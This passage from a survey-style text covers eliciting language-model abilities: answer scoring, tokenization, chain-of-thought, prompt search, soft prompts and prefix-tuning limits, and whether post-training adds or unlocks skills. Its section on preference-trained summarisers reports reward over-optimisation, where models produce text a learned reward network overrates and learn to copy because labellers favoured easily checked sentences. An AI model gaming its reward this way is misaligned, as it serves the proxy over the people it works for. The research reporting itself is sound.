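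*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) also gives a way to check whether competition from other wordings could have changed an answer. It can't have if the total probability of everything outside the list of options is smaller than the gap between the top two, because the runner-up would still lose even if it received all of that probability. For example, the answer would not change if the top two options have 50% and 30% and 10% lies outside the list, but it easily could if they have 2% and 1% and 95% lies outside.

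A tester can avoid most of this competition by printing the options in the prompt with the letters A to D and comparing only the probabilities of the letters. But this is harder for the model, which has to take in all the options and connect its choice to the right letter. Qian and colleagues found that scoring the full text of each answer was more informative than scoring letters for their 2-billion-parameter models. Letter scoring became increasingly competitive in larger models. A small base model that scores about 25% on questions with four lettered options, the same as guessing, may have learned many of the answers but be unable to handle the format.

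They also found that the scoring method affects how well a test shows progress. Accuracy doesn't improve until the right answer becomes the most probable one. If the right answer's probability rises from 5% to 30% while a wrong answer stays at 35%, accuracy stays the same. Scoring by the probability of the right answer shows the improvement, and Qian and colleagues preferred it for small models.

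Choices like these can change which model looks best. Qian and colleagues scored six Norwegian models, each trained on different data, under two reasonable set-ups. The two rankings differed on 12 of the 15 pairs of models. The model trained on MADLAD-400, a collection of web text, came first under one set-up and last under the other. Developers often use small models like these to decide what data to train a large one on, so the set-up could also affect which data they choose. The set-ups differed in five ways, including the answer format and whether models were scored on accuracy or probability, and the comparison doesn't show how much each difference contributed.

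### Layout and tokens

Changes that a reader would hardly notice can also affect the score. Zhao and colleagues wrote 15 versions of their film-review prompt. Some were laid out as questions and answers, some as conversations and some like web pages, and a few used different names for the labels. Some versions were more accurate than others on average, but accuracy within every version still varied widely with the choice of examples. The most accurate layout with one set of examples may not be the most accurate with another. Calibration raised average accuracy and narrowed the differences between versions. Because many versions also changed the wording, the experiment can't isolate the effect of layout.

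Layout can matter because it affects the tokens. An added space or capital letter can change how GPT-3's software divides a text, so two prompts that look almost identical may reach the network as quite different sequences. This is a serious problem for numbers. The number 70710 can be a single token or be split in several ways, and when the digits of two numbers are grouped differently, a network has difficulty learning to add them column by column. Adding a comma, as in 70,710, breaks the number into groups of at most three digits.

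In 2020, early users noticed that GPT-3 did arithmetic much better when the numbers had commas. Matt Brockman tested this on thousands of sums with numbers of different lengths, and accuracy appeared to rise several-fold. Dollar signs helped a little more. Commas change how numbers are split into tokens, but that may not be the only reason. People often use commas when they set out sums, so a comma could make correct arithmetic a more likely continuation. Either way, GPT-3 could do more arithmetic than it showed with plain digits.

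Users reported a similar improvement with anagrams when they put a space between the letters, which gives each letter its own token. This suggests that Brown and colleagues' word puzzles may have understated what GPT-3 could do, although the users' trials were informal and had no published scores. Users had little success getting GPT-3 to rhyme, a similar problem, even with phonetic spelling and several other formats.

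Nobody can tell in advance which layout will suit a given model. Qian and colleagues recommend testing each task with several prompts and using either the average score or the best one. The average shows how the model does with a typical prompt. The best score is closer to what the model can do, but luck inflates it. If five prompts all have a true accuracy of 60%, and their measured scores vary randomly by two points either way, the best of the five will average about 62%.

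### Room for intermediate steps

Some test formats make a language model answer before it has done enough computation. The model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, one pass through its layers, so if the first token after the question has to be the answer, it must work the answer out in a single pass. If it writes out intermediate steps first, later passes can build on them. To multiply 17 by 24, for instance, it can write that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, and then it only has to add the two.

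Users of GPT-3 were exploiting this in 2020. Reynolds and McDonell credit Zachary Robertson, who used a dialogue to lead the model through mathematical problems, and a Twitter user called KaryoKleptid, who did much the same through the game AI Dungeon. AI Dungeon ran on a version of GPT-3 further trained on text adventures, so the results from the game don't come from the original model. In both cases a person guided the model from step to step.

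Reynolds and McDonell wanted to remove the person from the process. They added the sentence "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps" to prompts for the largest original GPT-3 base model, run at a temperature of zero. In one printed example, the problem was to find f(f(3)), where f(x) is x times x. GPT-3 wrote out some working and correctly found that f(3) is 9, but gave the final answer as 27 instead of 81. For a word analogy from an American college entrance test, it listed a sensible four-step procedure but didn't carry it out. They report no scores for these prompts, so their examples show only that a general phrase could get a base model to set out its working.

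They also noted two practical difficulties. If the model states its verdict first, the text that follows is likely to justify the verdict, whether or not it is right. If the verdict comes last, the tester doesn't know when the working will finish. So they calculated, after each token, how likely the model was to continue with "Thus, the correct answer is", and inserted those words where the probability peaked.

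GPT-3 had scored barely above guessing in some subjects on a large multiple-choice exam. Reynolds and McDonell suspected that this was partly because the format required the answer in the first token, but they did not repeat the exam letting the model write out its reasoning first.

This became standard in 2022 under the name *chain-of-thought* prompting. *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (Khan, 2025) traces the name to Wei and colleagues, who reported large gains on arithmetic and common-sense problems when the model wrote out intermediate steps. Kojima and colleagues then found that the phrase "Let's think step-by-step" could have this effect without solved examples.

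Khan used GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems, to test whether more elaborate instructions still help newer models, all of them post-trained. One prompt gave only the problem, and another asked for step-by-step reasoning. A third told the model to act as a "pure mathematical reasoning engine" and to use only the numbers and relationships in the problem, with no outside common sense.

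On 100 problems, GPT-4o got 88 right with no instructions, 93 with the step-by-step prompt and 97 with the strict rules. In one problem, a host needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest because a quarter of guests don't turn up. The host invites 16 friends and bags cost $2 each, so the answer is $24. With the step-by-step prompt, GPT-4o allowed for the missing guests twice and answered $18, a mistake that the strict rules prevented.

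GPT-5 did worse with the strict rules. On 1,317 problems, it scored 96.36% with the step-by-step prompt and 94.00% with the rules, a difference of 31 problems. Khan attributes this to the model taking the rules too literally. The GPT-5 result is more reliable than the GPT-4o result, where the rules gained only four problems out of 100, but it comes from one run per problem. The model identifier is also dated ten months before GPT-5's release, so it is unclear which version Khan tested.

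Letting a model answer at length can also lower its score. Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, gave 1,485 problems to 31 models, most of them instruction-tuned, and found 115 on which the small models did better than the large ones. On those 115, asking for a short answer, such as under 50 words for mathematics, raised the large models' accuracy by 26.3 points, from 40.2% to 66.5%, and lowered the small models' accuracy by 3.1 points. Hakim concludes that the large models had been making errors because their answers were too long.

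The size of the gain is partly due to Hakim's choice of problems, which were ones that large models had done unusually badly on. Almost any change of prompt would probably have corrected some wrong answers. The result doesn't show that short answers would raise the score on all 1,485 problems. Accuracy fell for both large and small models when the prompt asked for the answer alone, without any working.

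## Automatic search for prompts and what a found prompt proves

The best wording and layout differ from model to model, so researchers have automated the trial and error. The search is hard partly because there are so many candidates. GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens gives about 3 × 10²³ five-token prompts. Testing one prompt also gives little guidance on which to try next, since a prompt one word away from an excellent one may be useless.

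Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, proved that finding the best text prompt of limited length is NP-hard, even when the task is a single question with a single answer. No known method can solve every case of an NP-hard problem in a time that stays manageable as the problem grows. But the proof uses networks built to make the search difficult, so it doesn't show how hard it is to find a good prompt for a real model.

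### Searching over words

Much of the early work used LAMA, a test of factual recall. LAMA has a hand-written prompt for each kind of fact, such as a person's place of birth. Given "The birthplace of Dante was", for example, the model should answer "Florence". In "How Can We Know What Language Models Know?" (2019), Jiang, Xu and colleagues looked for better wordings. They found Wikipedia sentences that mention both the subject and the answer of a known fact, and turned the words linking them into new prompts. They also paraphrased prompts by translating them into another language and back.

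They then scored the candidates on facts with known answers, using BERT, a model that fills in blanks instead of continuing text. BERT got 31.1% of the facts right with the hand-written prompts, 34.1% with the best single prompt for each kind of fact, and 39.6% with a weighted combination of several.

"AutoPrompt" (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) also considers strings that nobody would write. It starts with a row of placeholder tokens and improves them one at a time. The network represents each token as a list of numbers, called its *embedding*. The *gradient* is the direction in which a slight change to those numbers would most raise the probability of the right answers. From it, the program estimates what would happen if it swapped in any other token in the vocabulary:

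estimated gain = (embedding of new token − embedding of old token) · gradient

The dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. If the gradient is (2, −1) and the embeddings differ by (0.3, 0.1), the estimated gain is 0.5. The estimate is accurate only for small changes, and swapping a token is a large one. The program therefore also runs the model on the most promising candidates and keeps the best.

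AutoPrompt raised BERT's score to 43.3% with a single prompt for each kind of fact. Most of these prompts are gibberish to humans. This counts against the view that a prompt works by resembling the start of a suitable document, because it is hard to imagine a document that starts that way.

### Learned vectors

The embeddings don't have to belong to real tokens. *Soft prompting*, also called *prompt tuning*, puts a few extra embeddings before the input and adjusts their numbers in many small steps, using a set of questions with known answers, to make the right answers more probable. The model's parameters stay fixed, and the resulting embeddings usually match no word. *Prefix-tuning* does the same at every layer. *Prefix-Tuning* (2021) reports that learning only the input embeddings worked much worse. Scores improved as the prefix grew to 200 positions for summarising and ten for turning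 tables into text, then fell slightly with longer prefixes.

Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, used learned vectors to predict an additional 6.4% of the facts in LAMA compared with earlier searches. Learned vectors also give finer control over a model. When Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, gave an open model, LLaMA-7B, each of its 32,000 tokens as a prompt, they got 24,426 different completions. They got 46,812 by varying one learned vector instead, without exhausting the possibilities.

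Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, compared text prompts with soft prompts on a task small enough to try every text prompt. They trained small networks to predict the tosses of coins with random biases, then looked for a six-position prefix that would prepare a network for a coin that lands heads 20% of the time. The only tokens were heads and tails, so there were 64 possible text prompts. None made the predictions optimal, but a soft prompt did.

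This is because the ideal predictor for such coins gives heads a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2) after h heads in n tosses. Six tosses can bring that probability to 12.5% or 25% but not to 20%, and the next few tosses will easily change it. A soft prompt can put the network into a state that no sequence of six tosses would produce.

### Prompts written by a language model

A language model can also write the candidate prompts. In "Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers" (2022), Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues gave a model some solved examples of a task and asked it to infer the instruction. They scored its suggestions on labelled examples and kept the best. In one experiment, this produced a wordier version of "Let's think step by step" that raised an instruction-tuned GPT-3's score on the GSM8K maths problems from 40.7% to 43.0%.

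*Automatic Prompt Generation via Adaptive Selection of Prompting Techniques* (Ikenoue, Tashiro and Kuroyanagi, 2025) describes a system that writes prompts without using labelled examples. The system takes a description of the task, matches it to a group of similar tasks, and has Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro write a prompt using three or four techniques listed for that group, such as assigning a role or asking for a plan. On 23 difficult reasoning tasks, the prompts raised the average score of a smaller Gemini model from 23.9% to 28.0%.

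Most of that gain came from one counting task, where the score rose from 10.8% to 70.0%. Without that task, the average gain is about 1.5 points, and scores fell on ten of the tasks. Ikenoue and colleagues also left badly formatted answers out of the main scores, including answers cut off when the model ran out of space. This would favour a prompt that often led the model to run out of space on the hardest problems.

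### Choosing a prompt with few examples

Prompt searches that use many labelled examples weaken claims that a model can learn a task from a handful. Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021), in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, argue that a researcher who picks a prompt using a large labelled set and then reports a five-example score has used the whole set. They tested how well researchers can choose a prompt from the five examples alone.

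They tested nine models, from a small version of GPT-2 to the largest GPT-3, on 41 kinds of fact from LAMA. Each kind had 12 candidate prompts on average, including some from Jiang and colleagues' search. To score a candidate, they showed the model four of the five solved examples and measured the probability it assigned to the correct answer for the fifth. They repeated this with each example left out in turn, which is called *cross-validation*, and averaged the results over all 120 orders of the examples.

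Prompts chosen this way, or by a similar rule, scored 5 to 7 points below the best candidates. They closed only 20–40% of the gap between an average prompt and the best one. With the largest GPT-3, cross-validation picked the best prompt 21% of the time, against 9% for a random choice. For most of the smaller models, the chosen prompt beat the average one in only about 56% of cases. Using more examples, up to 40, did not consistently improve the results. The measured gap may be slightly too large, since Perez and colleagues appear to have picked the best prompt on the same test questions they scored it on.

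A user with five labelled examples can't expect to match the score of a prompt that someone else chose using a thousand. But a tester who wants to know what the model can do may use every available labelled example to choose a prompt, as long as the final score comes from new questions. Perez and colleagues recommend listing every prompt considered and counting the examples used to choose among them.

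### When the prompt contains the answers

A model's score on LAMA was meant to be a lower bound on the number of facts the model has stored. Zhong and colleagues asked whether this still holds when a program has fitted the prompt to labelled facts, because the fitting might store some of the answers in the prompt itself.

The length of a text prompt limits how much information it can carry. One GPT-2 token holds at most log₂ 50,257, or about 15.6 bits, so five tokens hold at most about 78 bits. That could in principle encode the answers to 78 yes-or-no questions, but not to a thousand. A soft prompt can hold far more, since a single input vector for the largest GPT-2 has 1,600 numbers, or 25,600 bits at 16 bits each.

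In the extreme case, the prompt supplies all the knowledge. *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (Hsu and Lai, 2026) proves that a one-layer network with random, untrained parameters can approximate any function in a broad class, given the right soft prompt. Each vector in the prompt stores one input and the function's value there. The network's output for a new input is close to an average of the stored values, with the nearest inputs counting most. Greater accuracy requires more stored values and therefore a longer prompt.

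Testing on new questions is the most important check. Yu and colleagues calculated how many labelled questions a search must use to guarantee that, whichever prompt it picks, the prompt's score on those questions is close to its score on new ones. The number grows roughly in proportion to the length of the prompt. With GPT-2's vocabulary and a five-token prompt, their formula gives about 49,000 questions for 95% confidence that the two scores differ by at most ten points. For 50 tokens, it gives about 450,000. If the test questions are kept out of the search, a standard statistical bound shows that only about 185 are needed for the same guarantee.

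Testing a prompt on new questions can reveal that it has memorised individual answers, but not that it has picked up a regularity in the data. If 60% of the people in a data set are native French speakers, a prompt that makes the model answer "French" every time will score 60% on new people too. Running the same search on a model with random parameters helps to detect this, because that model has no knowledge to bring out. When *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tried this with GPT-2, the prefix did much better than chance but barely better than always giving the most common label, and it appeared to have learned that label. A pretrained model's result is therefore evidence of knowledge only if it beats the random model's score, not just chance.

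However, Genewein and colleagues found soft prompts that made even an untrained transformer, the type of network used in GPT models, nearly optimal on two coin tasks. Its predictions worsened quickly beyond the 50 tosses used in the search. A weak pretrained model is also a useful comparison, because if the search helps it as much as it helps a strong one, the prompt may be supplying much of the answer.

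If a prompt passes these checks, the facts it brings out were probably in the model. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) counts a fact as stored if even one context brings it out, but as known only if the model can recall it both when the question is rephrased and when it is reversed. A low score is harder to interpret, because *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?* (2024) found that models hold more facts than even the best single prompt template reveals.

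### What a prefix can and cannot change

Petrov and colleagues asked what a prefix can make a model with fixed parameters do. Their argument concerns attention heads. For each token, a head assigns shares to the tokens it draws on, and its output is an average weighted by those shares. A prefix takes some of the total for itself. If A is the share that one token gives to another without a prefix, and a is the share the prefix takes, then

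new share = (1 − a) × A

Suppose a token gives three others 60%, 30% and 10%. If the prefix takes half, they get 30%, 15% and 5%, so the first still gets twice as much as the second. For a prefix of one vector, the output becomes

new output = a × v + (1 − a) × old output

where v depends on the prefix but not on the text after it. The prefix can push the output towards v, but it can't make the head look for different things in the text. Further training of the parameters can.

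They tested this on a one-layer network trained to sort digits in ascending order, which it did correctly 91% of the time. Further training on descending order gave 85% accuracy, while a learned prefix gave 0%. Another small network had learned four tasks, sorting in either direction and adding one or two to each digit, with nothing in the input to show which was wanted. It did each about a quarter of the time. With a learned prefix for one of the tasks, it did that task 90–98% of the time. The prefix seems to select the task, much like the function vectors that Todd and colleagues added to a network.

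A prefix could also combine skills. With a prefix, a 40-layer network trained on the same four tasks reached 93% on sorting and then adding one, a task it hadn't been trained on. But it reached 1% on a counting task, replacing each digit with the number of times it occurs. In a smaller network, adjusting as many of the model's own parameters as there were numbers in the prefix gave 92% on the counting task, so the size of the prefix wasn't the only obstacle.

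The formula for attention is exact only within a single layer, and only if the incoming text representations stay the same. The prefix changes that layer's output, which can alter attention in the next layer, though Petrov and colleagues argue that a prefix still can't do as much as training the parameters. A workshop abstract of *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* described prefix methods as "strictly less expressive" than full fine-tuning, but the later version has "potentially" instead of "strictly". The experiments used toy tasks, and how far the limits apply to large models is still an open question.

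*PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) reports that prefixes change attention patterns significantly in large models, and longer prefixes change them more. This may not conflict with the theory, which allows a prefix to take attention away from the text and to affect later layers. The prefixes performed badly despite these changes.

Other results show that the limit depends on the model's parameters. In 2024, Petrov and colleagues proved that some specially constructed transformers can approximate any function from one sequence to another when given the right prefix. *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?* (2025) explains that such a network needs only one attention head per layer, but its depth must grow with the length of the sequence. Hsu and Lai's result is broader because it holds for almost any random parameters. But both results concern learned vectors,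 which can hold far more information than words.

For text prompts, Yu and colleagues proved that a prompt much shorter than the answer has little effect on the average prediction over a long answer. A prompt that is far too long outweighs the question, so different questions of the same length with the same last token get nearly the same answer. These results cover extreme lengths and don't show at what length either problem starts in a real model.

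Petrov and colleagues suggest that if prefix-tuning fails on a task, the model probably lacks a skill the task needs. Genewein and colleagues found an exception when they wanted a network to predict a coin that lands heads either 20% or 80% of the time, with equal chances of each. The network had trained on coins of every bias, but no prefix of 6 or 25 positions made its predictions optimal, although further training did. Tosses in a prompt are evidence about one coin, and more of them narrow the estimate to a single bias, so they can't convey that the bias must be either 20% or 80%.

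## What further training changes: abilities made accessible or abilities added

Post-training could give a model abilities that no prompt would bring out, because it changes the model's parameters and a prompt, even a learned one, does not. But a model that does better after training may already have had the ability and only become more likely to use it. Researchers have disagreed about how often this explains the improvement, first for summaries, then for chat assistants and mathematical reasoning.

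### Trained summarisers

Soon after Radford and colleagues tested GPT-2 on summarisation with "TL;DR:", OpenAI researchers compared the base model with versions trained for the task. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) used a GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. The base model received a news article or Reddit post followed by the cue, with no solved examples. A supervised version learned from the summaries in the data set. A third version learned from about 60,000 human choices, each among four candidate summaries. These choices were used to predict which summaries people would prefer, and reinforcement learning then trained the model to write such summaries. OpenAI later used much the same method for InstructGPT.

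On news articles, labellers chose the preference-trained model's summaries over the base model's 91% of the time and over the supervised model's 80% of the time. But the model had mostly learned to copy, and 98% of the time it took whole sentences from the article. Copying kept its summaries truthful: when Ziegler and colleagues checked 30 summaries from each model, the article supported every claim in 29 of the preference-trained model's, 19 of the supervised model's and 6 of the base model's. They suspected that the labellers had favoured copied sentences because these are quick to check. The labellers also preferred the copied summaries to the journalists' highlights, and the first three sentences of the article to both.

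The base model already copied some of the time, and was accurate when it did, so training reinforced copying. The trained model also seemed to be selective about where it started. It opened with the article's first three words for 78% of all news articles, but for only 1.4% of those that began with a label such as "Fully charged:". The base model avoided these labels too, opening with the first three words for 10.4% of all news articles and 1.0% of those that began with a label.

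The method of training helps explain why it tends to build on what the base model does. The reward includes a penalty for moving away from the base model:

reward = predicted preference − β × log(new probability / base probability)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Ziegler and colleagues also give the ideal result of training on a reward of this form:

new probability ∝ base probability × e^(predicted preference / β)

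The sign ∝ means the right-hand side must be rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2% of the base model's summaries are good and that good ones score two points higher than the rest. With β at 0.5, training multiplies the weight of each good summary by about 55, so after rescaling, 53% of the new model's summaries are good. Lowering β to 0.25 raises that share to 98%.

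In this ideal case, training only changes how often the model produces each text. It can't make the model produce a text to which the base model gives zero probability, but a language model gives at least a tiny probability to almost any text, including a perfect summary of any article. Whether an ability was "already there" therefore depends partly on how rarely the base model showed it. Real training also falls short of the ideal, and the network may generalise from the texts it sees in ways the formula doesn't describe.

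Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) repeated the comparison in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, with larger GPT-3-style models and more careful labelling. They also gave the base models a better prompt, which contained as many high-quality example summaries as would fit into about 2,000 tokens, then the new post and "TL;DR:". They trained the supervised models on about 123,000 Reddit posts whose writers had added a summary, and started preference training from those models.

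The labellers compared each model's summaries with the ones Reddit users had written. They preferred the model's summary 61% of the time for a preference-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters, but only 43% of the time for a supervised model ten times its size. A supervised model learns to predict what a Reddit user would write, including careless summaries, so its training does little to make its summaries better than the users'. Preference training rewards the better summaries among those the model can already produce.

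Part of the advantage came from the preference-trained models writing longer summaries. Adjusting for length lowered their score against the Reddit users by about five points. The labellers also worked for thousands of hours, and Stiennon and colleagues couldn't afford to have people spend the same time writing good summaries to train a supervised model. The 61% and 43% therefore don't show that a model learns more from preferences than it would from equally careful examples.

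They also tried the models on the CNN and *Daily Mail* articles. Labellers rated the summaries from 1 to 7. The table gives the results for the models with 6.7 billion parameters.

| Source of the news summary | Average rating | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised on Reddit summaries | 4.41 | 127 |
| Base model with example summaries in the prompt | 4.60 | 142 |
| Preference-trained on Reddit posts | 5.25 | 175 |
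| Supervised on news summaries | 5.40 | 300 |
| The journalists' highlights | 5.54 | 314 |
| First three sentences of the article | 6.23 | 475 |

The larger base model, when prompted, did slightly better than the model supervised on Reddit summaries, probably because its prompt contained examples from the news. Among the models with 1.3 billion parameters, the supervised one did better. Training the larger model on Reddit summaries therefore improved its news summaries no more than a good prompt did. Training on preferences improved them more. The preference-trained model scored 0.65 points higher than the base model, and the researchers estimate, from how ratings rise with length, that the extra 33 characters in its summaries account for only 0.1 to 0.3 of those points.

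These ratings also cast doubt on the reference summaries that Radford and colleagues used to score GPT-2. Stiennon and colleagues looked at 20 articles for which labellers had strongly preferred the first three sentences to the reference summary. In 13 cases the reference summary left out a key point, and in 10 it contained information that wasn't in the article. A model that summarised such an article correctly would have received a lower ROUGE score as a result.

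Preference training can go too far. When the researchers relaxed the penalty for moving away from the starting model, the summaries first improved and then became worse, even though their predicted scores kept rising. The network that predicts preferences only approximates human judgement, and strong training leads the model to produce texts that this network overrates.

### From cues to plain requests

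By 2022, people no longer needed "TL;DR:" to get a summary from a GPT-3 model. In *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3*, Goyal, Li and Durrett (2022) asked an instruction-tuned version, text-davinci-002, to summarise articles in a certain number of sentences, and it kept to that number 98% of the time. They compared it with BRIO, a leading system trained on news summaries, and T0, a model trained on many tasks, including summarising, using 100 recent articles from CNN and 100 from the BBC.

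Readers picked GPT-3's summary as the best for 58% of the CNN articles, against 36% for BRIO, and for 57% of the BBC articles, against 30% for T0. But in tests on older articles with reference summaries, GPT-3 scored about seven ROUGE-L points below the trained summarisers on average, and lower than published scores for copying an article's first three sentences. GPT-2's low ROUGE score is therefore weaker evidence of bad summaries than it seemed in 2019, although Radford and colleagues also found many errors when they read GPT-2's summaries.

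The tuned model still had trouble with narrower requests. When it was given an article about classified documents at Donald Trump's home and asked who was a defendant or under investigation, it listed Trump, but also the FBI and the Department of Justice.

Goyal and colleagues did not report results for GPT-3 without instruction tuning, so the difference from GPT-2 could be due to the tuning or to GPT-3's size, which is over a hundred times GPT-2's. "Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization" (Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues, 2023) compared ten models using human ratings and concluded that instruction tuning, not size, was the key to summarising without examples. It also found that the poor reference summaries in standard data sets lower the scores of models given them as examples, so a base model prompted with them may look worse than it is.

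Ouyang and colleagues compared models on a much wider range of tasks. Their contractors preferred the answers of the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. When GPT-3 got a prompt with solved examples to make it follow instructions better, the figure fell to 71%. The prompt roughly doubled how often GPT-3 won, from 15% to 29%, but most of the gap remained. The contractors also preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the original GPT-3.

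The test favoured InstructGPT in one respect. Most of the requests came from OpenAI customers using an early version of InstructGPT, and they wrote to it as they would to an assistant. Ouyang and colleagues say that users seldom sent such requests to ordinary GPT-3. Someone who knew the base model would have written "TL;DR:" or set up a dialogue, and a single few-shot prompt is a rough substitute for a cue suited to each task.

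Some findings about InstructGPT suggest that training made existing abilities easier to bring out. InstructGPT could answer questions about code and sometimes followed instructions in languages other than English, though both were very rare in its instruction-tuning data. GPT-3 could do these things too, but needed more careful prompting. A few examples about code are unlikely to have taught the model to read code, but they could easily have taught it to respond to a question about code with an answer.

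Other changes are harder to describe this way. In tasks such as summarising, where the answer should use only information in the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time and GPT-3 41% of the time. A base model might do as well as InstructGPT with a prompt that suggested a very careful writer, but Ouyang and colleagues didn't look for one. Training also lowered the model's scores on some tasks, including translating from French to English and answering questions about a passage. They called this an "alignment tax" and greatly reduced it by mixing ordinary next-token prediction into the reinforcement learning. Like a low score before training, a lower score afterwards is ambiguous, because the model may have lost the ability or only become less likely to use it.

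### A thousand examples, or three

If further training mostly makes abilities accessible, a little of it should be enough. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) presents this view as the *superficial alignment hypothesis*, which holds that a model learns its knowledge and capabilities "almost entirely during pretraining" and that later training teaches it which format to use with people.

The researchers tested this idea by training LLaMA, a base model with 65 billion parameters, on only 1,000 requests and responses. Three quarters came from websites, mainly the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange and wikiHow, which publishes how-to articles. The researchers wrote another 200 and took 50 from a collection of language tasks. The requests varied widely, but the responses all had the style of a helpful assistant. The training used no reinforcement learning.

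People then compared the resulting model, LIMA, with other systems on 300 new requests. They rated LIMA's response as equal or better 43% of the time against GPT-4, 58% against Google's Bard and 65% against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained on human feedback. LIMA also tended to beat a version of LLaMA trained on 52,000 examples. Of 50 LIMA responses that the researchers read, 44 met the request. Most of those 50 requests resembled something in the training set, but 16 of 20 responses to requests less like the training examples were also acceptable.

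These results support the claim about format better than the claim about knowledge. A reader comparing two answers to a request for travel tips will notice tone and layout, but the test wasn't designed to find the hardest problems each model could solve. The comparison with GPT-4 counts ties in LIMA's favour, so readers preferred GPT-4's answer in the other 57% of cases. GPT-4 had a different base model, so this difference doesn't show what its post-training added. LIMA was weaker at refusing harmful requests. Its training data included 13 examples of such requests, and it responded safely to 6 of 10 requests with malicious intent.

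The data set is also larger than its count of 1,000 examples suggests, at about 750,000 tokens. With LLaMA's vocabulary of 32,000, each token can hold up to 15 bits, so the data set can hold at most about 11 million bits, compared with 78 for a five-token prompt to GPT-2. Ordinary prose carries much less than the limit, but the examples could still have taught the model more than a choice of format.

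*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) used no further training. Its method, URIAL, puts a general description of an assistant and as few as three fixed examples of good answers before every request. With the strong base models Mistral-7B and Llama-2-70B, URIAL did better in the paper's tests than the versions trained with instruction tuning, or with instruction tuning and reinforcement learning. The paper also compared the tokens that base and tuned models produce. For the most part these were almost identical, and they differed mainly in stylistic words, such as those that link one sentence to the next.

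A later paper, "Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?" (2024), tested URIAL on two standard sets of requests and found that it still did worse than instruction tuning, especially with more capable base models. Its results depended heavily on the sampling settings. Adding more well-chosen examples to the prompt narrowed the gap but did not fully close it. Similarly, a prompt made up part of the difference between GPT-3 and InstructGPT.

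A small average difference between a model's tokens before and after training doesn't show whether training added an ability or made one accessible. In a solution to a maths problem, 200 tokens may stay the same, and one changed minus sign may decide whether the answer is right. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) argues more generally that LIMA and URIAL show only that superficial methods work "to a certain degree", not how much of what a model learns in post-training is superficial.

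The argument is hard to settle partly because "knowledge", "capabilities" and "format" have no agreed definitions. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) notes that supporters of the hypothesis rely on three different kinds of evidence: that a few examples are enough, that changing a few parameters is enough, or that a prompt is enough. The paper proposes a definition based on algorithmic information theory, which measures the information in an object by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Such a measure could in principle put all three on one scale, by measuring how much information someone has to add to the base model before it does the task.

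### Training on the model's own answers

Ordinary instruction tuning can't fully show whether training exposes an ability the model already had or teaches it a new one, because the examples contain correct answers that the model could learn from. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) gave a base model only the questions, had it work out labels for them, and then trained it on those labels.

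Suppose the model has to label four claims as true or false: that lying is more harmless than honesty, that honesty is more harmless than lying, that cheating on a software test is more harmless than writing correct code, and the reverse. The method prefers labels that the model can predict from one another. For each claim, the model reads the other claims with their labels and gives a probability for the label in question. The score for the whole set is

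score = α × (sum of the log-probabilities of all labels) − number of contradictions

where α sets the balance between the two parts. If honesty and correct code both get "true", the labels follow a single idea of harmlessness, and each might have a probability of 0.9 given the others. If honesty and cheating both get "true", the labels fit no obvious idea, and each might have a probability of 0.4. The logarithms add up to −0.4 in the first case and −3.7 in the second, so the first set wins. The count of contradictions matters because a model can also predict labels easily if they are all the same.

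The search starts with a few random labels, usually eight. It then adds or revises one label at a time, repairs any contradictions, and normally keeps a change if the score goes up. Early on, it sometimes accepts a worse score to avoid getting stuck.

Wen and colleagues tried this with Llama 3 base models on four tasks: judging solutions to school maths problems, spotting common misconceptions, choosing the more helpful of two responses, and guessing which of two blog posts a man wrote. The table gives the percentage of new questions the models answered correctly after training on labels from different sources.

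| Task | Labels supplied with the data | Labels from GPT-4o | The model's own labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths solutions | 78.1 | 75.1 | 77.0 |
| Misconceptions | 92.0 | 81.9 | 90.9 |
| Helpfulness | 65.5 | 65.2 | 68.0 |
| Author's gender | 80.5 | 77.0 | 79.7 |

On the first three tasks, base models given no solved examples were often no better than guessing, even with a prompt Anthropic had carefully tuned to make them act as assistants. A tester who relied on that prompt would have concluded that the models couldn't judge maths solutions. After training on labels they had generated themselves, the models did almost as well as after training on the correct labels. On the fourth task, people got only about 60% right.

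Since nobody told the models which answers were correct, the improvement must have come almost entirely from what they had learned in pretraining. The only outside help was the rule about contradictions and the choice of questions. Wen and colleagues also tested whether other labels of similar accuracy would work as well. They added random errors to the correct labels until they were about as accurate as the model's own, and these labels gave clearly worse results. The model's mistakes seem to be consistent with what it had already learned about the task, which makes them easier to learn from than random errors.

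They also designed a task on which the method should fail: choosing the "better" of two poems, where the better one was always the one that mentioned the sun. Llama 70B did no better than chance. A model of that size can surely recognise the word "sun", but nothing in the unlabelled poems suggested that it mattered, and ordinary ideas about good poetry gave the model another way to label them. The method can bring out an ability only for a task that the model is likely to identify unaided. For an arbitrary preference, somebody has to provide labels or a description.

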